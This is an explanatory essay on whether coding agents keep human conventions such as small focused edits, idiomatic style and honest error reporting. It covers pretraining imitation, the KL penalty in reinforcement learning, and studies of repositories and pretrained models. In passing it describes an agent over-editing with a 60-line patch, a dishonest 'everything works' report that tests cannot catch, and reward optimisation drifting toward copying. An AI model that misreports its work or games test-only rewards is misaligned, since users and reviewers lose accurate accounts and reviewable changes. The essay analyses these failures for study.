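# Do coding agents keep human coding conventions? Imitation in pretraining and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning

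## The argument and the terms it uses

A coding agent is software that uses a large language model to read a codebase, edit its files and run commands to carry out a programming task. Companies first train the model to predict text and code that people wrote. They later train it by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well. For code, the score comes mostly from running tests. Coding conventions are habits of good programmers that tests do not check, such as changing no more than a task requires. A model could pick up these conventions from human code in the first stage, then keep or lose them in the second.

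*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives the example of a Python function with an off-by-one error, meaning that a boundary is one step too high or too low. Changing one line fixes the error, and the fixed function passes all five of the task's tests. Given the same broken function, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 new ones that validate the inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. This version also passes all five tests.

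Both repairs get the same test result because a test only runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. It does not measure the function's length or compare the code with the earlier version. Tests also miss any difference in behavior on inputs they do not cover. The long repair is much harder to review, because the reviewer has to read 60 new lines, decide whether each is safe, and work out how the result relates to what the original programmer meant. Zhu and colleagues add that a needlessly large change can hide new faults outside what the tests check.

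### Three conventions

The 60-line repair breaks the convention of small focused edits: change what the task requires and leave the rest alone. Here is an edit that follows it, in a function that adds up every run of neighbouring values:

```diff
 def window_sums(values, width):
-    return [sum(values[i:i+width]) for i in range(len(values) - width)]
+    return [sum(values[i:i+width]) for i in range(len(values) - width + 1)]
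```

The new line includes the last run, which the old line missed. A programmer who also renamed the variables, added type checks and split the function in two would be over-editing, which means changing more code than the task requires. Whether an edit is excessive depends on the task, so a large patch (the set of changes that a developer or agent submits) is appropriate when someone asks for a redesign.

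Idiomatic style is writing code the way experienced users of a language write it. Both of these loops print the same names:

```python
# works, but unidiomatic in Python
i = 0
while i < len(names):
    print(names[i])
    i = i + 1

# idiomatic
for name in names:
    print(name)
```

Honest error reporting has two senses. In code, it means letting a failure show instead of hiding it:

```python
# hides the failure
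def load_settings(path):
    try:
        return json.loads(open(path).read())
    except Exception:
        return {}

# lets the failure show
def load_settings(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return json.load(f)
```

If the settings file is corrupt, the upper version returns empty settings and the program keeps running without reporting the error. Programmers call this a swallowed exception, meaning an error that the code catches and then ignores or hides. The empty settings are a fallback, a substitute used when the intended code fails. Fallbacks are sometimes right, for instance where the file is optional and the documentation says so, but a fallback is a problem when nobody asked for it and nobody will notice it.

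The other sense concerns what an agent tells its user. Suppose an agent set out to repair eleven failing tests and managed nine. An honest closing message would be:

```text
Fixed the date parser. Nine of the eleven failing tests now pass.
The two time-zone tests still fail, and I did not find the cause.
```

The message "Fixed the date parser, everything works" would be false, but the code's tests would give the same result with either message because they don't check messages.

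### From predicting code to passing tests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

Here $\rho$ is the model and $x_k$ is the token at position $k$. In next-token training, developers show the model a very large body of text and code and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to each token that came next. A model with only this training is called a base model.

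This training teaches a model to imitate whatever people wrote, good or bad. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for summaries, the training pushes a model to put probability on all the human examples, including poor ones, and the objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between synonyms. The same is true of code, where the model is trained to reproduce a swallowed exception in one repository as much as a careful error message in another.

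Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, and works the same way on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for their InstructGPT models, with demonstrations by hired labelers. The resulting model imitates a selected group of writers, which is not quite the same as imitating the internet or public code.

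In reinforcement learning the model stops copying examples. It produces its own outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more probable. The model in this role is the policy, a probability distribution over outputs. In the early work on language models the reward came from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of several outputs a person would prefer. For code, developers can check the result directly. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, describes this as the same training loop with a verification function in place of the reward model. The simplest such function is a test reward:

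$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes all the tests for task } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For an agent, $y$ is a trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and observations on one task. The tests run on the final code, so the one-line repair and the 60-line repair would both receive a reward of 1.

### The KL penalty

Nothing in a test reward favours the short repair, so if the policy is to keep a preference for it, something else has to hold that preference in place. The candidate is a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier version of the model, the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

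$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In practice, as Lambert explains, the training code computes the log-probability of each sampled token under both models and adds up the differences.

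To get a sense of the size of a nat, suppose a bug has only two possible patches, one small and one large, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. If training raises the policy's probability of writing the large patch to 90%, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. If the reference model had given the large patch only 1%, a policy that always wrote it would have a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. The divergence is much larger when a policy takes up something the reference model hardly ever does than when it shifts between things the reference model already does often.

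The penalised objective subtracts this distance from the reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Training tries to maximize $J(\pi)$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the tasks $x$ in the training set and the policy's outputs $y$ for them, and the divergence is also averaged over the tasks. $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence. With $\beta = 0.1$, the drift to 90% large patches in the toy case would lower the objective by 0.037, about 4% of the reward for one passing patch. With $\beta = 0$ there is no penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe $\beta$ as setting how much reward it takes to justify a given departure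 from the reference model. The objective has an exact solution, which is a reweighted version of the reference model.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for expecting coding agents to keep human conventions has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Human repositories display the conventions.** Studies of repositories bear on this. Researchers can count how large human changes are, how closely code follows the idioms of its language, and how often it swallows exceptions.
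2. **Next-token training reproduces them.** The relevant evidence is tests of pretrained models, ideally base models, before any reinforcement learning has touched them.
3. **The test reward is indifferent to them.** Part of this is true by definition, since a coding convention is a habit that tests do not check. Whether a convention nonetheless helps or hurts a policy's chance of passing is an empirical matter, and training experiments bear on it.
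4. **The KL penalty keeps the policy near the model that has them.** Mathematics can settle what the penalty implies for an ideal optimiser, and experiments that vary $\beta$ can test it on real ones. Training reports matter as well, because a penalty that developers set to zero preserves nothing.

So the conventions survive reinforcement learning.

Observing deployed agents helps test the conclusion but gives only weak evidence about the premises. If an agent writes small patches, the cause might be the KL penalty, but it might equally be the examples in supervised fine-tuning, an instruction in the prompt or a reward for brevity. If it writes large patches, any of the four premises could be false. It therefore helps to ask separately, for each convention, whether it was in the data, whether the model learned it, and whether the KL penalty preserved it.

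The argument is reasonable but has weak points. It assumes that the test reward is indifferent to convention, which is more plausible for the off-by-one repair, where both versions pass, than for error handling. If a test requires only that a program not crash on a damaged file, the version of `load_settings` that hides the failure passes and the version that exposes it does not, so the reward pushes against the convention. Premise 4 also uses the word "near" loosely, since KL divergence is one number for the whole output and doesn't measure patch size or error handling separately. Finally, the reference model is often a fine-tuned model, in which case the penalty protects only the human habits that remain after fine-tuning.

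### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than large language models, and its first form is close to the argument above. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next note in a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make it obey rules of music theory. Because the rules covered only part of what makes a tune good, they penalised the network for diverging from a fixed copy of the original, so that it would keep what it had learned from real music. They noted that reinforcement learning had overwritten the original policy in earlier work. They thought it important to retain what a network had learned from data wherever "the true reward function is not available or imperfect".

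*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the KL penalty to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one task the model continued a passage of fiction, and people picked the most cheerful of four continuations. According to the paper, the penalty keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is still valid. It was also part of the definition of the style tasks, because people judged the style and the KL term was meant to keep the text coherent and relevant to the passage. Without the penalty, a policy trained on an automatic sentiment score produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different KL divergences from the original model, so the researchers adjusted $\beta$ during training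 to reach a target. The targets were 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for vivid description, over continuations of about 24 tokens.

In the same paper, the KL penalty did not stop a summarisation policy from becoming what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The labelers had instructions to mark down inaccuracy but had no instructions to mark down copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The original model copied occasionally, and it copied more after training because the reward favoured it. This does not contradict the claim that a habit survives when the reward is neutral, but it shows how much that claim depends on the reward being neutral.

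The other episode was an accident in which a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Training still kept the policy close to natural language, but now optimized for the worst-rated content. Overnight, the model learned to write sexually explicit text from any starting point, however innocent. One bug is weak evidence, but in this case the text stayed fluent while the reward changed its content.

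In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to larger models and measured the divergence from a supervised fine-tuned model instead of a base model. They wanted the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues followed the same method in 2022, but their models still got worse than the original GPT-3 at some public language tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text greatly reduced these declines. This is an early hint that habits from pretraining can need more protection than the standard method gives them, though these results concern abilities, not conventions.

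By 2022 the penalty was standard, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the motivation for it "is not widely understood". They explain that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie, even when the reward perfectly measures what people want. When the reward depends only on passing tests, ties are normal because every passing patch scores 1, and maximizing that reward does not favor tidy patches over untidy ones.

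*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained policies on an imperfect reward model and scored them with a "gold" one that stood in for real preferences. At any given KL distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same whatever the size of the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. This result may depend on the training settings, and the experiments did not look at code or style. But if coding conventions behaved the same way, a policy trained with a penalty would keep no more of them than one trained without it and stopped at the same KL distance.

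Most of this history concerns reward models, and the reasons for a penalty change when the reward comes from tests. With a reward model, the penalty helps keep the policy within the range where the model is reliable, but tests involve no such model. Lambert observes that rewards from verification are much less prone to over-optimisation, so the penalty now plays a smaller role. The argument about conventions relies on the purpose Ziegler and colleagues gave for their style tasks, where the reward covers one part of what people want and closeness to the reference model has to supply the rest. In 2019 the rest was coherent English, which the reference model produced in nearly every sentence. Small patches and honest error handling are harder to preserve this way, because the reference model may follow those conventions only some of the time.

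## Corpus studies: which conventions human repositories display

A repository holds the files of a software project and usually a record of every change people have made to them. The first premise requires that the three conventions appear there often enough for a model to learn them. Idiomatic style is the easiest to check, because researchers can measure how regular code is. Edit size and error handling need other kinds of evidence.

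### Idiomatic style

Programmers make many choices that no test restricts. In *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) point out that names, formatting and the order of methods do not change what a program does. They also report that identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) make up almost 70% of the characters in code. Their "naturalness hypothesis" is that software is a form of human communication, so large collections of code have statistical patterns like those of ordinary language, which programming tools can exploit. They attribute these patterns to developers' preference for conventional, idiomatic code, which is easier to understand and maintain.

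Hindle and colleagues had tested the idea in 2012, in *On the Naturalness of Software*. They used n-gram models, which predict each token from the few tokens just before it by counting how often each sequence occurs in a body of text. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(t_i \mid \text{the tokens before } t_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A score of 8 bits corresponds to a typical probability of 1/256 for the right token, and 2 bits to 1/4. Next-token training lowers this quantity (usually measured in nats instead of bits), so it pushes a model to learn any habit that makes human code easier to predict.

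The researchers removed the comments, trained a model on 90% of each body of text and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this ten times with different splits. English measured a little under 8 bits. The ten Java projects were far more predictable, with some below 2 bits.

Some of that difference must come from grammar, because Java allows fewer continuations than English does. In `for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)`, grammar requires the second semicolon, but programmers usually write `i++` after it out of habit. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, tried to separate the two. They gave a small neural network the grammatical structure of Java files and English sentences, and scored it only on how well it predicted the words and symbols. Without the structure, Java was about 3.4 bits per token more predictable than English.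 With it, the gap fell to about 0.9 bits, so grammar accounted for roughly three quarters of the difference.

They also deleted keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and the matching function words and punctuation from the English. This time the gap grew. In an earlier test with a similar network, full Java text was about 4.3 bits more predictable than English, and the difference rose to about 6.6 bits when only names and other content words remained. The pattern held in C, Clojure, Ruby and Haskell. Legal texts, recipes and essays by English learners fell between ordinary English and Java. This fits the idea that people fall back on familiar phrasing when a text is hard to write or when misreading it could have serious consequences, but it doesn't prove that programmers do so for these reasons.

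In *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, Rahman (2018) made a similar deletion and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. His collection covered 134 open-source projects in seven languages. Separators, keywords and operators made up 59% of the Java tokens. English needed about 2.9 times as many bits per token as Java with these tokens included, but only about 1.5 times as many without them. When the English came from programmers' answers on Stack Overflow, the ratio was 1.2 or less. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the earlier researchers, attributes the disagreement to the different ways the two teams removed syntax.

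The size of the gap with English matters less here than whether people prefer one way of writing a thing over another way that works equally well. The 2019 experiment measured exactly this. The researchers took expressions from popular Java and Python projects, rewrote them without changing what they compute, and compared the probabilities of the two versions under an n-gram model trained on other projects. For example:

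```java
if (count < limit)    // what people usually write
if (limit > count)    // the same condition, flipped
```

The next table gives the middle of the range that Casalnuovo and colleagues estimated for each rewrite.

| Rewrite | How much more predictable the original was | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two sides of an arithmetic operation (Java) | 0.75 bits | 1.7 |
| Flip a comparison (Java) | 1.2 bits | 2.3 |
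| Flip a comparison (Python) | 1.7 bits | 3.3 |
| Exchange variable names of the same type (Java) | 0.7 bits | 1.7 |
| Exchange variable names of different types (Java) | 1.7 bits | 3.2 |
| Add parentheses that make no difference (Java) | 0.3 bits | 1.3 |
| Remove parentheses that make no difference (Java) | no significant difference | about 1 |

Both versions compute the same thing, so the experiment is good evidence that human code reflects preferences that tests do not check. Most of these preferences are mild, and the experiment found no preference about removing parentheses.

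The same researchers showed pairs of versions to 60 people on a paid-task website who had a median of four and a half years of Java experience. They picked the version the model rated more probable 61.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority agreed with the model on 80% of the flipped comparisons but only half of the added parentheses, because people tended to like extra parentheses whatever the model predicted. The frequency of a form in a corpus is therefore a usable but rough guide to what programmers think is good.

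Much of this style is specific to each project. Hindle and colleagues found that each of their ten Java projects was easier to predict from its own code than from any of the other nine. In the 2019 experiment, adding a record of nearby code to the model raised its preference for the original Java arithmetic from 1.7 times to about 8 times. This did not help in Python, where the researchers suggest that projects may share a "Pythonic" culture. So a coding agent that has learned the average style of public code may still write in the wrong style for a particular project unless it also follows the surrounding files. Maintainers seem to care about this, as Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu cite earlier research in which projects more readily accepted pull requests (changes proposed for review) that matched their style.

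These numbers have two limitations. First, Rahman and both Casalnuovo teams drew heavily on the most popular projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, but a model trained on public code in general also learns from a lot of weaker work. Second, code can be very regular without resembling what people write. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that human-written Python, Java and C was harder to predict than code from three language models. This difference matters where developers add machine-written code to the training data.

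### Predictable lines and correct lines

Next-token training favours whatever is common, and there is some evidence that common code is also better code. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten open-source Java projects. They treated the lines each fix deleted as buggy and the lines it added as fixed, then scored every line with a model that had learned from the rest of the project and the surrounding file.

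Among fixes that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines were about 1.7 bits per token less predictable than other lines, and their replacements were about 1.6 bits more predictable than the lines they replaced. These differences shrank to about 0.8 and 0.55 bits when the researchers included fixes that deleted up to 30 lines. One explanation they offer is that large fixes also change ordinary lines that had little to do with the bug.

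The link between bugs and unpredictable code holds only on average. In one counterexample, a developer had copied a line containing the name `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change it to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line was easy to predict because it already appeared elsewhere, and correcting it raised the score by 5.75 bits. The method also counts a line as buggy only if somebody later fixed it, so it treats a bad habit that everyone shares and nobody corrects as normal code.

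Imitation should therefore favour correct code over isolated slips, though not over common mistakes.

### Edit size

Programmers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes stored with a short message. Ray and colleagues chose which commits to study by counting deleted lines. The median was two, and the top quarter had 30 or more. These figures are rough because the paper is inconsistent about whether it counts whole commits or single files within them. The researchers excluded changes that deleted no lines or more than 30. About 95% of the remaining bug fixes deleted fewer than 15 lines.

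Most human changes in these projects are small by this measure, with a long tail of large ones. Counting deletions leaves out the lines people add, however. The fixes in the study deleted 88,058 lines and added 204,242, or about 2.3 lines added for each one deleted, so some growth is normal when people repair code.

A small commit can still be unfocused. Someone fixing a bug may also rename a variable or tidy a neighbouring function, then commit everything together. Herzig and Zeller call this a tangled change. *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* reports that up to 15% of bug fixes in five open-source Java projects consisted of several tangled changes. *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, an extended version of the work, gives a range of 7% to 20%.

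The share looks much larger when researchers count lines instead of commits. *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits* estimates that only 17% to 32% of the changes in a set of bug-fixing commits modified the source code to fix the bug. Four people labelled each changed line, and a label counted if at least three agreed. The typical bug-fixing commit therefore contains a lot besides the repair. The other changes are not necessarily careless, since a good repair often comes with a new test or updated documentation.

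So human repositories follow the convention, with frequent exceptions. A model that imitated these bug fixes perfectly would produce tangled ones between 7% and 20% of the time, by the commit-level count. If a reference model wrote tangled fixes at that rate, a policy that always wrote them could have a KL divergence from it as low as 1.6 to 2.7 nats, compared with 4.6 nats for the rare habit in the earlier toy case.

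These figures describe what programmers do, which can differ from what they ask of each other. A maintainer may want each commit to have one purpose but still merge a tangled commit because it contains an urgent fix. A model would learn the rule only from places where someone has written it down, such as a contributor guide or a review comment.

### Error handling

The clearest example of honest error reporting in these studies comes from Lucene, a text-search library. In 2002 its code created a directory without checking whether the operation had worked. A later fix, slightly simplified here, made the failure visible:

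```java
// before: a failure goes unnoticed
directory.mkdir();

// after: a failure stops the operation
if (!directory.mkdir())
    throw new IOException("Cannot create directory: " + directory);
```

In Java, `mkdir()` returns false when it fails, and the old code ignored this value. Ray and colleagues scored the old line at 9.21 bits and the new code, which checks the return value, at 5.34. They describe the check as the usual pattern, so in this case the code that checks for failure was also more predictable to a language model. However, this is only one example, and they chose it to illustrate where their method worked well.

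Predictability is a poor guide to exception handling in general. Ray and colleagues noticed that the first line of a `catch` clause, the part of a Java program that receives an error, was much easier to predict than the average line. That line is the same whether the code goes on to report the error or to swallow it:

```java
catch (IOException e) { }                          // swallowed

catch (IOException e) {
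    throw new RuntimeException("Save failed", e);  // reported
}
```

To find out which convention a repository displays, someone has to check what its exception handlers do and count each kind. If empty handlers are common, they will score as natural code. Bug histories are also likely to undercount them, because people fix the errors they notice and nobody sees a swallowed exception. Many empty handlers will be among the lines that never changed, which a study like Ray and colleagues' treats as the healthy comparison group.

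The training data can therefore contain many examples of both the convention and its opposite, and the surrounding code may determine which one a model reproduces. A model is likely to add another error-reporting handler to a project where every handler reports its errors, while an agent that imitated its surroundings well would add another empty handler to a project full of them. Style is highly local, which supports this, although the style experiments did not test exception handling.

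### Finished files and recorded edits

What a model can learn about editing from a repository depends on the form of the data. The simplest form is a snapshot, the text of every file at one moment. A snapshot shows names, layout and error handling, but no edits. For example, a snapshot taken after the one-line repair to `window_sums` from the first section contains the corrected function but not the original, so a model cannot learn from it whether the programmer changed one line or rewrote the whole file.

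Training on snapshots teaches a model the probability of finished code, $p(\text{file})$. An editing task calls for something else:

$$p(\text{new file} \mid \text{old file}, \text{request})$$

A commit supplies all of this because it links the old code to the new code and includes a message describing the purpose of the change. Ray and colleagues had to reconstruct such pairs from the history with a standard file-comparison tool. A company preparing training data can do the same and combine the message, the old code and the new code into one text. If it keeps only the latest version of each file, the only evidence left about the size of human edits is what people wrote about it in prose.

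For a model trained only on snapshots, two of the conventions might conflict. Suppose the old file is correct but written in an unusual style. A strong preference for typical code would favour rewriting the unusual parts, which is over-editing if the task was to fix one boundary. But code also tends to repeat what is near it, which gives a model that has the old file in its context a good statistical basis for copying most of it. The corpus studies show only that both tendencies exist in the data, and tests of pretrained models are needed to find out which is stronger.

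Edit data drawn from commits includes tangled commits, which mix unrelated changes. A training example that pairs the message "fix date parser" with a repair, two renamed variables and a reformatted file trains a model to make all of those changes in response to such a request. Filtering out large commits would remove some of these examples, but small commits can be tangled too.

### What resembles an agent's report

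The second sense of honest error reporting concerns what an agent tells its user, and source files contain almost nothing like that. The closest match in a repository's history is the commit message, where the person who made a change briefly describes it. These messages are informative enough for research that Ray and colleagues found their bug fixes by searching them for words such as "bug", "fix" and "defect".

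But a commit message can also leave out some of the changes in the commit. Researchers commonly link a bug report to every file in the commit that fixed it. Herzig and Zeller estimated that tangled changes, where one commit combines unrelated edits, caused at least 16.6% of source files to be linked to the wrong bug report. Anyone who read those commits as accounts of a bug fix would be misled in the same way.

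Commit messages also come mostly from finished work. A programmer who fixes nine of eleven failing tests will often keep working on the other two, or save the partial work on a private branch that is never merged. A sentence like "the two time-zone tests still fail, and I did not find the cause" is more likely to appear in a bug discussion or a review thread than in a merged commit.

Programmers also write explanations for each other on question-and-answer sites. For his English sample, Rahman took only Stack Overflow answers that the asker had accepted and that had at least ten positive votes. This is a sensible way to get clear writing, but it also selects for answers that worked. A developer who filtered training data similarly would give the model many confident explanations of success and few admissions that something was still broken.

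## Tests of pretrained models: which conventions they reproduce

The second premise is that next-token training reproduces the conventions in human code. This training produces a conditional distribution, which is a separate set of probabilities for every context. A model therefore swallows exceptions at one rate in code that follows careful handlers and at another in code that follows empty ones. Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposes calling these systems "corpus models" because the name better reflects where they come from and what they contain. A corpus of public code contains both careful and careless projects.

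Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose 80% of projects are careful and swallow one exception in ten, while the other 20% are careless and swallow six in ten. The chance that the next handler swallows its exception is

$$p(\text{swallow} \mid c) = \sum_{k} p(\text{swallow} \mid k)\; p(k \mid c)$$

where $c$ is the code so far and $k$ is the kind of project, careful or careless. With no code to go on, the chance is 20%. After two swallowed exceptions the project is 90% likely to be a careless one, and the chance rises to 55%. After two handlers that report their errors, it falls to 12%. A model that makes this adjustment predicts the training data better than one that always answers 20%, so training pushes the model to continue careful code carefully and careless code carelessly.

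### Bugs in the prompt

The best-known test of this used Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues expected Codex to complete "confused code with confused code", even where it could do better (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). They wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 short Python problems, with mistakes such as off-by-one errors. Most of the solutions ran without crashing but gave wrong answers. They then asked Codex to solve 158 problems, and before each one they showed it three worked examples that were either all correct or all buggy.

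Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. It attributes the growing gap to imitation, since buggy code in the training data is likely to be followed by more buggy code, which a better predictor will predict more often. Chen and colleagues think that confusion from strange prompts, the other possible explanation, had little effect because GitHub contains plenty of code with such bugs.

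In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) collected 16,899 real bugs from Java projects, each of which a developer had later fixed by changing one statement. They gave each model the code leading up to each bug and checked whether it wrote the original bug, the later fix or something else. They also tried adding a machine-written comment above the spot, based on either the fixed or the buggy code.

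| Model | Wrote the bug | Wrote the fix | Bugs per fix | Bugs per fix, comment based on fixed code | Bugs per fix, comment based on buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Davinci | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| CodeGen 16B | 4,299 | 3,296 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.54 |
| PolyCoder 2.6B | 3,924 | 2,096 | 1.87 | 1.45 | 2.13 |

These ratios cover only places where a person had already made a mistake, so they don't measure how often Codex writes bugs in general. They also leave out the roughly 60% of completions that matched neither version. The researchers checked a sample of those by hand, and about 90% were wrong in some other way.

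Comments based on the fixed code can reveal the answer, so the last column is a fairer test of whether a comment helps by itself. Codex still improved with the comments in that column, but CodeGen and PolyCoder got worse. The researchers suggest that a comment makes the model draw on better-documented code from its training, but their results support this only for Codex.

A later study, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025), found a more even balance between fixes and bugs on a different set of Java bugs. The researchers gave seven models the code before 546 known bugs and compared the next line each model wrote with the buggy and fixed versions. When near matches are counted, the models averaged about 151 fixes and 149 bugs each. CodeLlama-13B wrote the exact fix 57 times and the exact bug 42 times, while GPT-4o wrote the exact fix 151 times and the exact bug 152 times.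 Guo and colleagues note that so many exact matches suggest GPT-4o had seen these projects in training. A model that remembers a buggy line is still imitating its data, but this is little evidence of how it would respond to careless code it had never seen.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, reported a much larger effect that is weaker evidence of imitation. They reversed one operator in the opening lines of a correct solution and asked the model to finish it. One of their problems asks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero:

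```python
balance = 0
for op in operations:
    balance -= op      # the correct solution has +=
```

When one operator in the function's opening lines is reversed, the usual next line, `if balance < 0`, gives wrong answers. The function can still work if the next line tests whether `balance` is above zero. When CodeGen-2B continued correct openings, 54.9% of its programs passed the tests, but only 3.1% passed when the opening had one reversed operator. With no opening lines, 9.3% passed.

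In 90% of the failed cases, CodeGen's common completions stayed the same despite the bug, whereas they would have changed if the model had detected it and produced similarly careless code. The researchers call this insensitivity and suggest that the model may fall back on common patterns from its training data. So context affects what models write, but a single wrong character in it can have no effect.

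### Insecure code in the repository

Bugs are an imperfect stand-in for coding conventions because tests can catch them. Security flaws are a closer match because insecure programs often pass every functional test. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested coding agents on identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

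In one experiment, agents added a web application to a repository, sometimes alongside unrelated ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that both worked and were secure was 3.4% lower on average than when there were no existing applications. The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects, where agents filled in missing code at the site of a known memory flaw. Their results with secure and less secure surrounding code differed by 35.4% on average.

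Flaws that could not apply to the new task had little effect. This suggests that the agents copied particular patterns rather than matching the general level of care in the surrounding code, a narrower effect than the Codex result. Telling agents to follow the existing style increased the copying, while security warnings reduced it but did not stop it. When asked to review their own insecure code, agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so inability to recognise a flaw does not explain most of the copying.

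These agents had all been through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The results show that agents now in use still depend on context in this way, but they cannot show how much of that dependence comes from pretraining. Post-training may also encourage it, because users generally want new code to match their project.

### Names and style from context

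*Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (2025) notes that a completion model by itself has little information about the current project, and that a smaller model with better context can outperform a larger one.

*Deep Learning-based Code Completion* (2025) tested a model with and without information about relevant method calls. Of the completions it got right at least once, 78.1% were right both ways, 13.6% only with the extra information and 8.3% only without it. The information therefore increased the number of correct completions by about 6%. The experiment shows that a model can pick up a project's names, but not whether it also picks up idioms or layout, which don't affect whether a program works.

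Prompts can change style a great deal while correctness stays the same. In *Show and Tell* (2025), 317 of 320 generated programs passed their tests, but their average length depended heavily on the prompt:

- 2,560 tokens with no guidance
- 2,036 tokens with sample code to follow
- 1,113 tokens with a few written principles about minimal code
- 759 tokens with both

Defensive code, which guards against errors and bad input, followed a similar pattern. When the researchers asked for a revision to improve "readability, maintainability, and error handling", the programs became longer and more defensive regardless of the first prompt. Written principles worked better than examples in this study, whereas an instruction had barely helped Codex in 2021. One possible reason is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions. Another is that shortening a program is easier than avoiding subtle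 bugs.

The surrounding code affects how an agent works as well as what it writes. Trivedi (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code 660 times on matched pairs of clean and messy repositories. The agent passed equally often on both, but on the clean ones it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and revisited files 34% less. Trivedi works at SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality.

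### Where model code departs from human code

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, compared four small models with human programmers on 230 Java methods from real projects. They looked at conditions such as `x > 5`, which programs use to check inputs and handle special cases. The human methods averaged about two conditions, and the generated ones between 1.4 and 1.8. By the researchers' measure, 43.1% of the generated methods that compiled were less robust than the human versions and 14.1% were more robust. This measure in effect counts distinct conditions, so some lower-scoring methods may have been simpler without being worse.

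The models were closer to human practice in exception handling. About 3% of the human methods caught an exception, compared with 1% to 3% of the models' methods. For the best model, though, 3% is only about five methods, and the measure does not distinguish handlers that report an error from those that silently ignore it.

The same study shows how a model can learn a habit that does not appear in its output. The researchers always took the most probable next token, so a token with a 40% chance never appeared if another had 50%. In 69% of the places where a needed condition was missing, `if` was among the model's three most probable tokens. This suggests that the model could have produced the check, but the evidence is weak because so many Java statements begin with `if`.

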